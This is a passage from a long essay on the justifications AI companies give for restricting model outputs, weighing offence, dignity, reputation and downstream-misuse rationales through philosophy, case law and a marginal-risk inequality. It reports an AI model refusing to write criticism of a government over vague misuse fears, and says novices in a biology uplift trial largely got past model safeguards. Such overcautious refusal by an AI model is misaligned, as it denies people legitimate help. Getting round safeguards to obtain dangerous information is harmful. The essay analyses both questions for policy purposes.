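The ruling would not protect every explicit story, since Harlan pointed out that the jacket was not erotic and so could not be obscene. The public feed is also a harder case than the corridor. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) the Court let regulators act against a radio station for an afternoon broadcast of a comedian's monologue about swear words. It reasoned that broadcasts enter the home without warning and that children can hear them. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) the Court refused to extend that reasoning to Congress's restrictions on indecent material online, partly because internet users seldom came across such material by accident. Social-media companies had not yet begun choosing what their users see next. The private chat is an easy case under all three decisions, because the only reader asked for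 the text.

### OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore

OpenAI's first published rule on this subject came close to an offence rationale. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, the company told its models in May 2024 to avoid content that would "not be appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting", and gave erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity as possible examples. The standard makes sense in an office, where colleagues cannot easily leave, but a novelist working alone has no colleagues to offend, and much of what she reads would fail it.

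OpenAI soon added exceptions. The February 2025 version, which Slashdot quotes, allowed such material in "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts", and the October 2025 Model Spec replaced "creative" with "artistic" (OpenAI, 2025). The exception is hard to apply to fiction. In one example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved reply keeps the sexual tension but leaves out the explicit detail. The story is obviously fiction, so being fiction does not seem to be enough to qualify. If the exception depends on literary merit, the model has to judge a story's merit before writing it.

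OpenAI also ranked its rules by who could override them. Users could override the rule against gratuitous abuse, so a computer science professor who asked for a roast would get one. Feinberg's principle explains this, because the professor consented. Only OpenAI could relax the rule on erotica and gore. OpenAI said it had rules at this level partly because it might want to vary them by a user's age. Since an adult's consent did not lift the rule, offence cannot explain why it applied to private chats. A comment beside the rule suggests that OpenAI had other concerns, since it was exploring a "grown-up mode" for age-appropriate contexts but would still refuse sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, which wrong real people.

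In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. In September 2026 Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the existing limits remained in place.

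The objections that stopped the feature were mostly about harm. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes the Financial Times on fears that a sexual chatbot could encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the feature, and that one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The age-checking system also mistook minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time, which could let in some 12 million of the 100 million under-eighteens who use ChatGPT each week.

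The worry about minors proves too much if it means nobody should offer adults anything that many children would also obtain. Bookshops sell explicit romance novels without checking ages. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law against selling adults books that might corrupt the young. Justice Frankfurter compared the law to burning the house to roast the pig. A defender can answer that a novel does not reply to a lonely fifteen-year-old every night. This is a good answer, but it applies much more to a continuing erotic relationship with a chatbot than to one story about a train. Android Authority reports that OpenAI wants to study both explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decides, and the results could justify different rules for the two.

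OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes most rules in the new version as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. By that standard, a firm limit on erotica for adults would have to be justified by the need to protect someone, and disgust would not be enough.

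Other companies restrict different content. xAI's January 2025 policy prohibits sexual content involving children and pornographic likenesses of real people, but not erotica in general, and TechSpot contrasts OpenAI's caution with the "Spicy mode" of xAI's Grok. These restrictions concern people who can be wronged, but users still made Grok undress real people in photographs. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy forbids sexually explicit content, including depictions of sex acts and erotic chats. This ban covers stories that users request as well as ones they don't want, so offence explains it poorly, and Anthropic would need another reason to defend its full scope.

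### Waldron on dignity

The best reply from defenders is that some speech that looks merely offensive is harmful. Jeremy Waldron argues this about hate speech in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). He imagines a Muslim man walking with his two young children in New Jersey, past a sign telling people not to serve Muslims, speak to them or let them in. Waldron is less concerned with how the father feels than with whether he can still count on shops, schools and neighbours to treat his family as ordinary members of society. He calls this assurance part of a person's dignity, and thinks that lasting, visible messages of hatred weaken it.

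Dignity in this sense is an interest, so an attack on it can be a harm by Feinberg's definition. Waldron sharply distinguishes such an attack from offence. A pamphlet that ridicules the Koran may hurt a Muslim reader deeply, but it attacks a belief, whereas the sign attacks the reader's standing as a citizen. His account therefore protects religious dissent better than the simple offence rationale. Ronald Dworkin objected that if a majority forbids people to argue against anti-discrimination laws, it loses some of its right to impose those laws on them. Waldron replied that a well-drafted ban leaves people free to make that argument in less abusive terms.

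An AI company's version of the principle might be that it should not help publish material telling a vulnerable group that society does not accept them as equals. *To Kill a Mockingbird* (1960) contains slurs, a lynch mob and a jury that convicts an innocent man because he is Black. The principle would still allow the novel, since it depicts hatred without telling Black readers that they deserve it. *The Turner Diaries* (1978), a novel by the American neo-Nazi William Pierce that celebrates the extermination of Jews and non-white people, does tell them that. A supporter of Waldron may be content to see it restricted, but someone who wants even that book to remain legal will think the principle restricts too much.

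OpenAI's 2025 rule on hateful content gave novelists less room. It allowed depictions of hatred from "an objective point of view" in critical, analytical or educational contexts but, unlike the rule on erotica, did not mention art. A convincing bigot in a novel does not speak from an objective point of view, so a model that read the rule strictly might refuse to write the lynch mob's dialogue, even though Waldron's reason does not justify refusing.

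Waldron's argument is also about what people can see. OpenAI's model should refuse to list all the reasons for putting Christians in camps. Such a list would threaten the assurance of every Christian in a town if it were on posters there, but in a private chat only the person who asked for it would see it. The dignity rationale supports refusing the request to the extent that the user is likely to publish the list. OpenAI has a more direct reason to refuse a user who wants new taunts to use against a gay child at his school, because he has already said whom he means to hurt.

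### Langton on subordination

Rae Langton defended a different claim about harm in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993). She started from J. L. Austin's point that people often do something in saying something. An umpire puts a player out by calling him out. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa enacted that Black people could not vote, his words took away that right. Langton says such speech subordinates people because it ranks them as inferior, deprives them of powers or makes discrimination against them legitimate.

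The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon had claimed that pornography subordinates women, and Langton argued that it might do so by making sexual violence seem legitimate. Langton also argued that it might silence women. If a man has learned from pornography that "no" is part of the game, a woman who says "no" may fail to refuse him because he does not recognise it as a refusal. On this view, pornography can itself subordinate women, as well as cause their subordination later, so studies of whether viewers become violent cannot settle whether it subordinates women.

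The argument depends on pornography having authority. A spectator who shouts "Out!" does not put a player out, because only the umpire has the authority to do that. Langton accepted this and said that whether pornography has authority over people who learn about sex from it is a question of fact. Leslie Green objected that parents, churches and governments contradict what pornography teaches and have far more authority.

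The general principle is that companies should not produce material that speaks with authority to rank a group as inferior or to legitimise mistreating its members. This allows most fiction that depicts hatred, because an actor who plays the apartheid legislator doesn't take away anyone's vote. But Langton and Caroline West later argued that a story can teach lessons about the real world through its background assumptions. In Ian Fleming's *The Spy Who Loved Me* (1962), the heroine tells readers that women love to be taken by force. Anyone who would let shops sell that book but stop a chatbot from writing a similar passage has to show that the chatbot speaks with more authority than Fleming did. This is plausible when a teenager asks the chatbot for advice about sex, but hard to believe when an adult asks it for a story to his own specification.

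### When a company does not want its name on something

A company may also refuse simply because it does not want people to associate it with erotica or gore. OpenAI listed reputation among its goals in 2025. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that the adult mode was too risky for a feature that would have added little to OpenAI's business.

This reason passes the test easily. If a company may decline to make what it does not want its name on, then a children's publisher may decline horror stories and a Christian bookshop may decline to stock *Life of Brian*, which hardly anyone would dispute. But like the fear of an embarrassing screenshot, this reason concerns the company, not harm to others, so it gives a rival no reason to refuse the same request.

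It should also affect how the model refuses. If a user asks for the story about the train, the model can fairly say that this company doesn't offer explicit fiction. Telling him that his request is harmful would be an accusation that the company's concern for its reputation doesn't support. That concern is also weaker when another business builds an erotic-fiction app on the company's model and sells it under its own brand, since most readers will never learn whose model wrote the stories.

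## Testing the downstream-misuse rationale: responsibility for what others do

A man who asks a model for an explicit story and reads it alone has hurt nobody, but a man who asks about poisons might go on to kill someone. Companies refuse many requests because of what the user might do next. At its barest, their argument runs:

1. Companies should not produce anything that someone could use to do harm.
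2. Someone could use this answer to do harm.
3. So the company should not produce this answer.

A poisoner could use a school chemistry textbook to find out which substances are toxic, a burglar could learn from a crime novel to wear gloves, and a gang could plan a robbery by encrypted message. Nearly everyone who gives the downstream-misuse rationale wants to keep chemistry textbooks, crime novels and encrypted messaging available, so its first premise is false as stated.

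The rationale is still harder to dismiss than the offence rationale, because a poisoning victim suffers harm in Feinberg's full sense. But someone else chose to kill her, so a better principle needs a criterion for when the supplier of an answer shares responsibility for that choice.

### Scanlon on giving reasons and giving means

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed one such principle in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). Under his "Millian Principle" (quoted in full in teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare), two kinds of harm can never help to justify a legal restriction on expression. The first is the harm of coming to hold false beliefs, and the second is harm that listeners do merely because the speech led them to think the act worth doing. Suppose a pamphlet convinces a reader that he should break his landlord's windows, and he does. The state may punish him, but it may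 not cite the damage as a reason to ban the pamphlet.

Scanlon argued from autonomy. An autonomous person, he thought, has the final say over what he believes and which reasons he acts on, and so could not let the state decide which arguments were safe for him to hear. Once the reader has weighed the case for breaking windows and accepted it, he acts on his own judgment.

Speech that supplies the means to do harm is different. Telling a frustrated robber the combination of a safe gives him the ability to steal, but no new reason to. Scanlon also imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers how anyone could make nerve gas in the kitchen. He thought the law could obviously stop the inventor from handing out the recipe, just as it could stop him from handing out the gas.

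On this view, the state could not stop a model from writing an essay in favour of abolishing the police on the grounds that the essay might persuade violent people. Scanlon's exception lets the state consider the harm that might follow from instructions, but doesn't make that harm decisive. If it were decisive, governments should also ban encrypted messaging and chemistry textbooks, since both give criminals the means to do harm. The distinction protects persuasion well but does little to separate dangerous instructions from ordinary ones.

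Scanlon later gave up the argument from autonomy. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), he calls it a mistake because it is "implausibly broad". For example, governments may be right to forbid a firm to lie about its products, even though the harm begins with what buyers come to believe. He now starts from people's interests. We have an important interest in making up our own minds about politics, and a government that could ban political speech for misleading us would plainly threaten it. A ban on false advertising may not threaten our interests at all. Scanlon still accepts his old principle about false beliefs for public discussion of how we govern ourselves. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, still draws on Scanlon's 1972 paper to defend wide tolerance of expression.

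Both versions probably protect the essay about the police, but only the version that Scanlon abandoned protects an advertisement for a fake cancer cure.

### Howard on the duty not to incite

Jeffrey Howard denies that a listener's free choice clears the speaker of responsibility. His fullest article on this is *Dangerous Speech* (Howard, 2019), which he previewed in *Should we ban dangerous speech?* (Howard, 2018). He defines dangerous speech as speech that risks inspiring listeners to commit criminal violence, and he thinks we owe it to innocent people not to engage in it without a compelling reason.

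Howard argues in *Free Speech and Hate Speech* (Howard, 2019) that when one man urges another to kill and the other does it, both are blameworthy, and the killer's guilt does not reduce the inciter's. This answers the objection that the attacker alone is to blame. Inciting a murder may even be worse than committing one, since it draws another person into wrongdoing. In reply to Scanlon's early work, Howard argues that autonomous citizens, who want to hear arguments and decide for themselves, are also potential victims and could coherently ask their government to protect them from speech that inspires attackers.

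The point about blame is convincing, but the duty needs limits. A truthful report of police brutality might enrage a reader into attacking an officer. Howard's exception for compelling reasons presumably covers the report, because the public needs to know about the brutality. Whether it covers *Natural Born Killers* is less clear, because Oliver Stone had no compelling need to make the film. To exempt the film, a supporter of the duty has to add that the risk must reach some minimum level, and that one couple among millions of viewers is too few to reach it.

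Howard also distinguishes having a duty from enforcing it by law. Officials may abuse a ban or draft it too broadly, and arguing back may work better than banning speech. These worries apply mainly to the state, because a company that refuses to write a speech urging an attack on a mosque is following its own duty without legally punishing anyone.

### Intent and imminence in *Brandenburg*

American law enforces a duty like Howard's only in emergencies. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, organised a televised rally at which speakers advocated violence against Black Americans and Jews. Ohio convicted him of advocating violent crime, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). It held that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. As Howard explains, the Court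 thought that if people still have time to reflect or argue back, the law must allow the speech. The Court applied the same idea in *Ashcroft* when it held that a mere tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify banning speech.

Almost nothing a model writes would fail the *Brandenburg* test, because its reader is usually alone at a keyboard and the company does not intend to incite violence. If the test covered instructions, it would also protect Scanlon's inventor, as long as his readers took a week to make the gas. But the reasoning behind *Brandenburg* fits instructions poorly, because it relies on people having time to argue back. Argument may dissuade a man from poisoning a reservoir, but it cannot stop a working recipe from working.

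### Stopping one person's speech to prevent another's crime

In 1993, during a bitter pay dispute between teachers and a Pennsylvania school board, an unknown person illegally recorded a phone call between two union officials. One of them talked of blowing off the board members' front porches. Someone left the tape in the mailbox of a man who opposed the union, and he passed it to a radio host, Frederick Vopper, who played it on air. The officials sued under laws against disclosing illegally intercepted calls.

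The government defended those laws partly as a way to discourage eavesdropping, arguing that fewer people would record calls if nobody could legally use the tapes. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Vopper. Justice Stevens wrote that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it, and that it would be remarkable to suppress a law-abiding person's speech to deter somebody else's crime. He allowed for rare exceptions and cited *Ferber*, the case on images of real child abuse.

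Applied to models, this suggests punishing the poisoner and leaving the chemistry answer alone. That is a sensible starting point, but *Bartnicki* only partly supports it. The crime in that case was over before Vopper broadcast the call, so the broadcast didn't help anyone commit it. Two of the six justices in the majority stressed that the ruling was narrow, because the call concerned a threat of violence and a public dispute. Punishment also does little to deter an attacker who expects to die.

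### A manual for murder

In March 1993, James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son Trevor and the boy's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired Perry in order to inherit the boy's medical settlement. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by a small press, Paladin, and had followed much of its advice. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding the murders.

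Paladin wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment protected the book whatever its purpose, so it conceded for the sake of argument that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire. A trial judge ruled for Paladin, but in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) the Fourth Circuit let the suit go ahead. The judges held that helping a criminal is not protected merely because it is done with words, and that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy rather than detailed training in murder. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

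The judges expected few publishers to face such suits, because novelists and news broadcasters hardly ever intend to help a murderer. Requiring intent therefore protects thrillers very well. *Hit Man* itself reportedly began as a novel. The requirement also makes a law less likely to scare honest speakers into silence, and Howard notes in *Freedom of Speech* that some scholars would require specific intent for speech crimes for that reason.

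Intent is much less useful to a company deciding what its model should write. No AI developer wants its customers to commit murder, so a rule against intentional help would never require it to refuse anything. The rule would even allow instructions for making a nerve agent, as long as the company hoped nobody would use them.

### Knowing what one person plans

Under a 1999 US federal law, a person can be liable for what he knows as well as what he intends. The law makes it a crime to teach someone to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information about doing so, with the intention that someone use it in a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give such teaching or information to a particular person while knowing that he intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is twenty years. A chemistry lecturer who explains why some compounds explode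 commits no offence, but he would if a student had already told him of a plan to use the lesson to blow up a particular building.

Anthropic draws a similar line in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says Claude should help a user who asks how to whittle a knife, but not one who asks how to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister. Claude may also stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if he then claims to be joking. Most people would expect the same of a woodwork teacher, so the principle is consistent with the standards we apply in ordinary life.

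Its weakness is that a dangerous user can hide his plans. A company might therefore try a broader principle and refuse whenever it knows that some users will misuse an answer. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can be nearly certain of this for almost any answer, including the one about whittling.

The Supreme Court considered this broader kind of knowledge in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State had killed thirty-nine people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism, arguing that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms to recruit and had done too little to remove it. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding a crime means consciously taking part in it, whereas these companies had treated the Islamic State much like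 any other user. He acknowledged that terrorists use social media for terrible ends, but wrote that "the same could be said of cell phones, email, or the internet generally", and that we don't usually blame phone companies for crimes their customers plan by phone.

The Court went further in March 2026. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for failing to police or cut off customers who downloaded music illegally, and a jury awarded them a billion dollars in 2019. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) reports that Cox won, and that a provider is now liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it induced the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed on the result. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v.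 Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to argue that other forms of secondary liability should survive.

Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* suggests that the ruling in *Cox* may affect generative AI services, but it is too early to conclude much more from it. *Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute and *Cox* concerned copyright, and both were about who must pay damages, not what a careful company should refuse to do. Still, they show that knowing in general that some people misuse a service is a poor basis for blame, since it would make phone companies responsible for nearly every conspiracy planned by phone.

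### Volokh's three exceptions

*Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, is the most thorough treatment of the problem. Volokh defines crime-facilitating speech broadly enough to include chemistry textbooks, thrillers that accurately describe a crime, newspaper stories that name a witness, and websites that explain how to pick locks. Most such speech is also useful to honest people, and publishers can't make it available only to them.

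Volokh doubted that intent should decide these cases. Suppose two publishers sell the same manual, one because he hopes for murders and the other because he wants the money. A murderer could use either copy equally well, and so could a detective or a novelist. Juries would have to guess at motives, and an honest publisher with unpopular opinions might lose.

He proposed that the First Amendment should protect crime-facilitating speech with three main exceptions:

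- The speaker tells a few people who he knows are likely to use the information for a crime.
- The speech belongs to one of the few kinds that have almost no lawful use, such as publishing strangers' passwords.
- The speech could help cause extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has lawful uses.

The proposal handles the standard comparisons well, since it would not restrict chemistry textbooks, crime novels or newspapers. It might not restrict *Hit Man* either, because detectives and novelists can learn from the book and one contract killing does far less harm than a plague. People who think the Fourth Circuit was right may see this as a reason to reject Volokh's view, or at least to add an exception for manuals written for criminals.

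### Direct and facilitated harm in Claude's constitution

Askell and colleagues treat a harm as generally worse when Claude causes it directly than when a third party freely chooses to cause it with Claude's help. They consider a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who then breaks into a house. They also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked, just as people would blame a financial adviser more for moving a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative than for doing so on the client's instructions.

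This ranking is plausible, but it isn't enough to decide whether the locksmith should cancel his class. Facilitated harm counts for less than direct harm, and how much it counts depends on other considerations the constitution lists, such as how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether the information is freely available. How much help a model adds has to be measured.

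Claude can weigh these considerations by imagining a thousand different users sending the same message and looking for the best single response to all of them. If they ask which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, most are curious or careful, and the answer helps them avoid an accident. If they ask for a weapon that could kill a city, even one user who would use it is enough reason to refuse. Suppose one asker in a million would use the answer to kill a million people. Each answer would then cause one death on average, and satisfying the other askers' curiosity could not justify that. A locksmith can reasonably teach a lockpicking class in which one student in a thousand turns burglar, because that averages only a thousandth of a burglary per student.

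The constitution also advises more hesitation when a user asks for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if they are available elsewhere, because giving them freely would not suit Claude's character. That reason, like a publisher's wish to keep its name off certain books, may justify Anthropic's choice without showing that a refusal would protect anyone.

### Four principles and three requests

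The table applies four principles to three requests from an ordinary user who has not mentioned any criminal plan. The requests are for a thriller in which a woman poisons her husband, an explanation of why some chemicals react violently, and a complete protocol for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

| The company should refuse if ... | Thriller | Chemistry answer | Weapon protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
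| Intent: it means to help someone commit a crime | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, since the company wants no attack |
| Knowledge: it knows that this user plans a crime | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, since he has kept quiet |
| Specificity: the output is a usable method for a crime | Allowed, if the scene leaves out the working details | Allowed | Refused |
| Severity: the output could contribute in any way to mass killing | Allowed, since there is one victim | Refused, since weapon-makers need basic chemistry | Refused |

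The intent and knowledge tests are too permissive on their own, because they allow the protocol. The specificity test gives the right answers in these cases, but it would also prohibit the locksmith's class, which teaches a complete method of opening other people's doors. The severity test is too restrictive as well, because it would prohibit chemistry books.

Specificity and severity work better together. A company that refuses only usable methods for mass killing would still answer the chemistry question and write the thriller, and it would not restrict the locksmith. For smaller crimes, it could add knowledge of the user's intent as a criterion, so that its model stops helping a user who has said he wants to poison his wife.

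The combined principle does not cover a novelist who asks for a real poison, an exact dose and a way to avoid detection, since she has revealed no plan and the method would kill only one person. A company could reasonably extend the principle to less severe harms when an output is very specific and the lawful use does not need the detail. Readers of a thriller cannot tell whether the dose is correct, so the model can write a frightening scene without the correct one. It should not leave out all accurate detail, though. In 1977 a nurse in London who was reading Agatha Christie's *The Pale Horse* recognised the poisoning symptoms it described in a sick child whose illness had baffled the doctors.

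Scientific publishing is a harder comparison for the combined principle than crime fiction. Journals print detailed methods so that other scientists can repeat the work, and some of those methods involve dangerous germs. Anyone who would stop a model from supplying such a method should be willing to consider the same limit for a journal. An American government advisory board proposed one in 2011, when it asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. It reversed its advice a few months later, after seeing revised papers, and the journals published them. Scientists disagreed over how dangerous the details were and how much other researchers needed them, and a company has to answer the same questions about its model.

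## Measuring what a restriction prevents and what it costs

A company needs to know how much harm an answer would add, and how much honest people would lose without it, before deciding whether its model should give a novelist the exact dose of a poison or a scientist a method from a journal. Even rough estimates can support a misuse rationale that seemed to prove too much, or undermine one that seemed obviously right.

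### Marginal risk

An output's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. A burglar who asks a model whether to wear gloves already knows the answer from television, so the model's reply adds no burglaries, even if he commits one that night. Researchers who measure how much a model improves a user's ability call the improvement uplift.

The marginal-risk framework comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Critics had warned that criminals would use these models for scams, hacking and biological weapons. The paper argues that the risk must be compared with what criminals can do using closed models or older tools, such as web search.

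Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, estimates how much of it already exists, and lists the existing defences. She then looks for evidence that the model increases the threat, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states her assumptions. For example, criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models existed, and spam filters catch many of them whoever wrote them, so a model that can write one adds less risk than it first appears to.

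When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. On their own, those six did not show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) still found that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

### Weighing harm against benefit

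Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework provides no way to weigh marginal risk against benefits. A simple inequality can do that. Suppose many people send a model the same request, and the company must either answer all of them or refuse all of them. Four quantities matter:

- *m* is the share of requesters who are malicious.
- *u* is the added chance that a malicious requester succeeds because of the answer.
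- *L* is the loss if he succeeds.
- *b* is the benefit of the answer to an honest requester.

The numbers favour refusing when

*m* × *u* × *L* > (1 − *m*) × *b*

The left side is the average harm each answer adds, and the right side is the average benefit each refusal denies honest people. Suppose, using invented figures, that one requester in 1,000 is malicious, an answer raises his chance of committing a crime successfully by one percentage point, each successful crime does $1 million in harm, and an answer is worth $5 to each honest requester. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are malicious, and answering them leads to ten extra crimes, costing $10 million. Refusing all the requests would cost the honest requesters just under $5 million, so the company should refuse.

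| Invented case | *m* | *u* | *L* | *b* | Harm per answer | Benefit per answer | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful help with an ordinary crime | 0.001 | 0.01 | $1 million | $5 | $10 | About $5 | Refusing |
| Slight help with an ordinary crime | 0.001 | 0.001 | $1 million | $5 | $1 | About $5 | Answering |
| Tiny help with a catastrophe | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | $10 billion | $5 | $10 | About $5 | Refusing |

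If the answer helps the criminal only a tenth as much, the company should give it. In the catastrophe case, malicious requesters are rarer and the answer hardly helps them, but the loss is so large that the company should again refuse. A loss of $10 billion is plausible. American agencies value a life at slightly over $10 million when they assess safety rules, so a loss of that size is equivalent to a little under a thousand deaths.

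The benefit of answering must also be marginal, counting only what the answer adds to other available sources. Easy availability elsewhere weakens the case for refusing, but it also makes a refusal less of a burden on honest people. For example, critics of a refusal often point out that the information is already on Wikipedia, which makes *u* small. Honest people can read Wikipedia too, so they lose only a little time.

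### Why "it could be misused" proves too much

Someone who says only that an answer could be misused is claiming that *m*, *u* and *L* are all above zero. That justifies refusing only if *b* is zero, because then any harm, however unlikely, outweighs the benefit. This is why the same reasoning would also condemn chemistry textbooks.

In a study of political speech, the Oversight Board quotes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declining to write material criticising a government, partly because the text could "be used in ways I cannot predict", which is true of any leaflet. The model also mentioned possible danger to individuals, which is a better reason, but it listed risks without giving any weight to the value of criticising a government.

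The full inequality gives a fairer assessment of encryption. The calculation is easier here per user per year than per request. Suppose one in 1,000 users of an encrypted messaging service is a serious criminal, encryption raises that criminal's chance of success by one percentage point, and each success costs $1 million. The harm is then $10 per user a year. If protection against thieves, blackmailers and nosy officials is worth $50 a year to an honest user, the service should remain available.

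These figures are also invented, and a police chief might say that encryption raises a criminal's chance of success by ten percentage points, not one. The harm would then be $100 per user, which would favour a ban. But *u* should measure only what the ban would change. Many criminals would install another encrypted program, while most honest people would use whatever came with their phones, so a ban might remove most of the benefit and only part of the harm. The police chief and the defender of encryption disagree about facts that investigators could study, and pointing out that criminals use encryption is not enough to settle the dispute.

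A company that rejects a ban on encryption because nobody has measured the harm can't consistently restrict its own model based on a similar guess about harm.

### Trials of how much models help

Researchers have tried harder to measure *u* than the other three quantities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from summer 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received training only in safety and in how to use language models. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests,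 so the trial measured what unrestricted models could add and is a good guide to what a restriction might prevent.

Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. Of the people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. But the models often recommended wrong genetic sequences and materials for another task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

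The evidence does not establish that *u* was zero. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6 per cent success rate without models, that range runs from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about nine.

A more precise result might settle whether to refuse help with an ordinary crime, but hardly any trial could settle it for a catastrophe. With the figures in the table, refusing to help with a catastrophe is worthwhile once *u* exceeds about 0.000005, or one extra success in 200,000 attempts. A trial with 153 people cannot detect an effect that small, so a null result is no reason to answer.

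Models helped much more with work done on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses despite the models' safeguards, so the safeguards prevented less than their designers intended.

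The two results are compatible, because someone can learn to plan an experiment correctly and still kill the cells when carrying it out. They suggest that laboratory skill was a bigger obstacle than knowledge for novices in 2025. Neither trial shows how much a model would help a trained biologist, who already has that skill. Models have also improved considerably since the trials.

### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

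A developer can also reduce *u* by making the model itself less capable. The Chinese company Moonshot did this before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it did not want to extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

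| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

How much risk the release added depends on which model it is compared with. It added a lot compared with Moonshot's earlier model, K3, because K3.1 Pro solves more than twice as many tasks. But attackers could already download DeepSeek's model, which does slightly better. Compared with that model, the released version added little risk, whereas the uncut version would have given attackers something new. The cuts therefore achieved Moonshot's stated aim, even though they lowered the model's score by only about a tenth.

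The cuts don't seem to have hurt ordinary programmers much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7 per cent on a demanding coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Measuring the loss properly would require running the uncut version on the same test. Security staff probably lost more than other programmers, because they break into their own systems to find flaws before criminals do.

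The scores also show how quickly a finding about marginal risk can go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, and they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used them for this. They expected such judgments to change as models improved. A freely available model can now exploit four out of five flaws in a test, which is a good reason to revisit their judgment.

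### What refusals cost honest people

The right side of the inequality, what people lose because of a restriction, gets less attention, partly because wrongful refusals seldom make the news. Researchers measure over-refusal by sending models harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

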